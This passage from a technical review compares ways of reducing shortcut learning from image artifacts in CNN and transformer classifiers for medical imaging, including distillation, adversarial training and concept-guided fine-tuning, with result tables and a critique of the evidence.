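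Hakemi and colleagues choose $r$ by checking how much the worst group improves and whether another group becomes the worst. This requires a set of images with known groups, although they describe their method as needing no group labels. A hospital would need some artifact labels to choose $r$ this way.

The method also needs a feature that is specific to the cue. In a test on handwritten digits, it could remove every digit except 3, which Hakemi and colleagues attribute to the features that 3 shares with 8. Hair over a mole could cause the same problem if the classifier detects hair and the pigment network with the same features. A ruler or a coloured patch should be easier to isolate, but they didn't test the method on medical images.

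### Changing the features inside the backbone

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Boland and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on a fifth of the training images, without artifacts, and then trained the student on the rest, where an artifact was correlated with the diagnosis. They attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers of both networks and added the difference between their predictions to the usual loss:

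$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \sum_l D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_l^{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_l^{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $p_l$ is the predicted probability at layer $l$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two predictions match. If the student detects the artifact and so becomes confident in an early layer, the second term penalises it because the teacher is not yet confident there.

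They planted either faint noise or a small square in the training images. They then measured the difference in sensitivity between images where the artifact agrees with the diagnosis and images where it conflicts, with zero being ideal. The table shows results for ResNet-18 when the artifact's correlation with the diagnosis was set at 95%.

| Method | Chest, noise | Chest, fixed square | Chest, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, moving square |
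|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| GroupDRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| JTT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| CutMix | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Distillation | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Reweighting barely helped against noise or a fixed square. CutMix worked well against squares but not against noise, which makes sense because pasting one image into another can cover a small square but can't remove noise that fills the image. In Ghosal and Li's experiments, however, CutMix greatly reduced a CNN's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so its benefit depends on the artifact as well as the backbone.

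Distillation also improved overall performance when the artifact was no longer informative. After training on chest X-rays in which a fixed square was perfectly correlated with pneumothorax, AUC was 0.53 with standard training and 0.75 with distillation, almost the same as for a network trained on clean images (0.76). Boland and colleagues report neither average nor worst-group accuracy. Their comparison also somewhat favours distillation, because it used information from images known to be clean, through the teacher network, and because they ran the other methods with recommended settings rather than tuning them to these data.

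The teacher doesn't need many images. Even one trained on 56 skin images substantially reduced the student's reliance. But the teacher's training images must be nearly free of easily learned artifacts. The student did noticeably worse when noise or a fixed square appeared in only 5% of the teacher's X-rays showing disease.

#### Would distillation work in a transformer?

The distillation experiments used only CNNs. Because the method compares predictions rather than features, Boland and colleagues expect it could carry over to transformers. They leave open whether image-wide artifacts would also affect confidence in earlier layers of a transformer than local artifacts do.

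Methods that reduce reliance on spurious correlations may not work on both kinds of backbone. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's fine-tuned networks, the transformer DeiT-Ti encoded a digit in the corner of the image in earlier layers than the CNNs did. A method that targets only the late layers might therefore reduce a local shortcut in a CNN but miss it in a transformer. Covering the whole depth would be safer. In ResNet-18, using five randomly chosen intermediate layers in each pass through the data worked about as well as using all 17. Using only the final output was much worse, with a sensitivity gap of 0.66 instead of 0.08 for a fixed square on chest X-rays.

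#### Removing the artifact from the features

Disentanglement tries to separate the features of the disease from those of the artifact. Boland and colleagues point out that this often requires artifact labels and assumes that the artifact carries no useful information about the disease.

Adversarial training has a similar aim. A second network is trained to predict the artifact from the backbone's features, and the backbone is trained to make that prediction fail. Attia and Mukherjee tried this with EfficientNet-B4, using the brightness of the image border as the artifact. Accuracy was 83.3% on the original skin images but 73.4% on synthetic backgrounds, slightly below the average for standard training. Brightness is only one property of the background, so the network may still have used colour or texture. They trained this version only once, and on a CNN.

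#### Guiding the network's explanations

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, change which parts of the image a network uses. Their method was designed for ViTs:

1. Ask a language model for visual features of each class, such as a long beak for a bird.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark those features in the training images.
3. Calculate a relevance map, a type of heat map, for the network's prediction.
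4. Fine-tune the network to increase relevance inside the marked area and reduce it elsewhere, while keeping its original predictions.

If $\Phi_q$ is the relevance of location $q$, $S$ is the marked area and $\bar S$ is the rest of the image, the loss for the map is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{map}} = -\frac{\lambda_1}{|S|}\sum_{q \in S}\log \Phi_q \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{q \in \bar S}\log(1-\Phi_q)$$

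where $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1.2$, so relevance outside the marked area has the larger weight. In a ViT, the calculation of $\Phi$ follows the attention weights back from the output. A CNN has no attention weights, so Elisha and colleagues use its intermediate feature maps instead.

They fine-tuned three ViTs and one CNN, ConvNeXt-V2, on 1,500 photographs from half of the ImageNet classes. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns cover only the classes left out of fine-tuning. ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

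| Network | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 80.4 → 81.4 | 17.2 → 25.4 | 34.3 → 41.0 |
| DINOv2 (ViT) | 81.1 → 81.4 | 21.4 → 29.1 | 41.4 → 47.2 |
| DeiT-III (ViT) | 82.2 → 82.6 | 21.0 → 28.6 | 40.9 → 47.7 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 (CNN) | 86.5 → 87.3 | 22.7 → 31.0 | 42.6 → 49.2 |

The CNN gained about as much as the ViTs, even though it needed a different kind of relevance map. None of the networks lost accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

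These figures need checking, though. Elisha and colleagues also report an overall ObjectNet accuracy of 54.3% for ViT-B after fine-tuning, but 43.5% for the classes used in fine-tuning and 41.0% for the others. Overall accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy on both groups of classes, so the two sets of results must come from different evaluations or contain an error.

Their tests also include no medical images, and they have no worst-group accuracies because they lack groups defined by a known cue. The researchers deliberately allow useful context, such as water for a duck, so if the method were applied to X-rays, a language model could suggest a chest drain as a feature of pneumothorax in the first step. Fine-tuning would then strengthen the shortcut, so a radiologist would have to review the list of features before training.

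### Are the gains larger than the gaps between backbones?

The single-weight experiment on Waterbirds comes closest to answering this question. Before the edit, ViT-B/16 was 14.0 points ahead of ResNet-50 in worst-group accuracy. The edit raised ResNet-50 by 17.9 points and the ViT by 4.3, which cut the ViT's lead to 0.4 points, less than the ViT's standard deviation of 0.9 points.

The CNN's gain is also larger than the gaps between backbones that Ghosal and Li found on the same data, which were 8.8 points between ViT-B/16 and the best BiT and 10.8 points between Swin-Base and ConvNeXt-B. The ViT's gain does not exceed those gaps, but the ViT had less room to improve. The edit removed 72% of ResNet-50's errors in the worst group and 40% of the ViT's.

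This doesn't mean the correction works better on convolution than on attention. The ViT had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned in another study, so the gap before the edit was not due to architecture alone. The ViT's smaller loss of average accuracy could also reflect better recognition of the birds. In the Gaussian calculation, removing an artifact cue lowers accuracy less when the disease cue is stronger.

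The available results on medical images are not enough to compare how well these methods work on CNNs and transformers. Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert by 35 points with BiomedCLIP features, but Nadir and colleagues didn't apply it to a CNN pre-trained on the same data. They report results for JTT and DFR on ResNet-50, but not the network's performance before either correction. CAMEO and distillation have only been tested on CNNs, and no worst-group accuracies have been reported for either method.

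A direct test would compare the worst-group accuracy of a comparably trained CNN and ViT on the same medical images, each with and without the correction. It would also need more images in the rare groups. The ISIC 2020 split that Nadir and colleagues used has only 27 malignant test lesions with a ruler, so a ten-point difference between two backbones in that group would amount to about three images.
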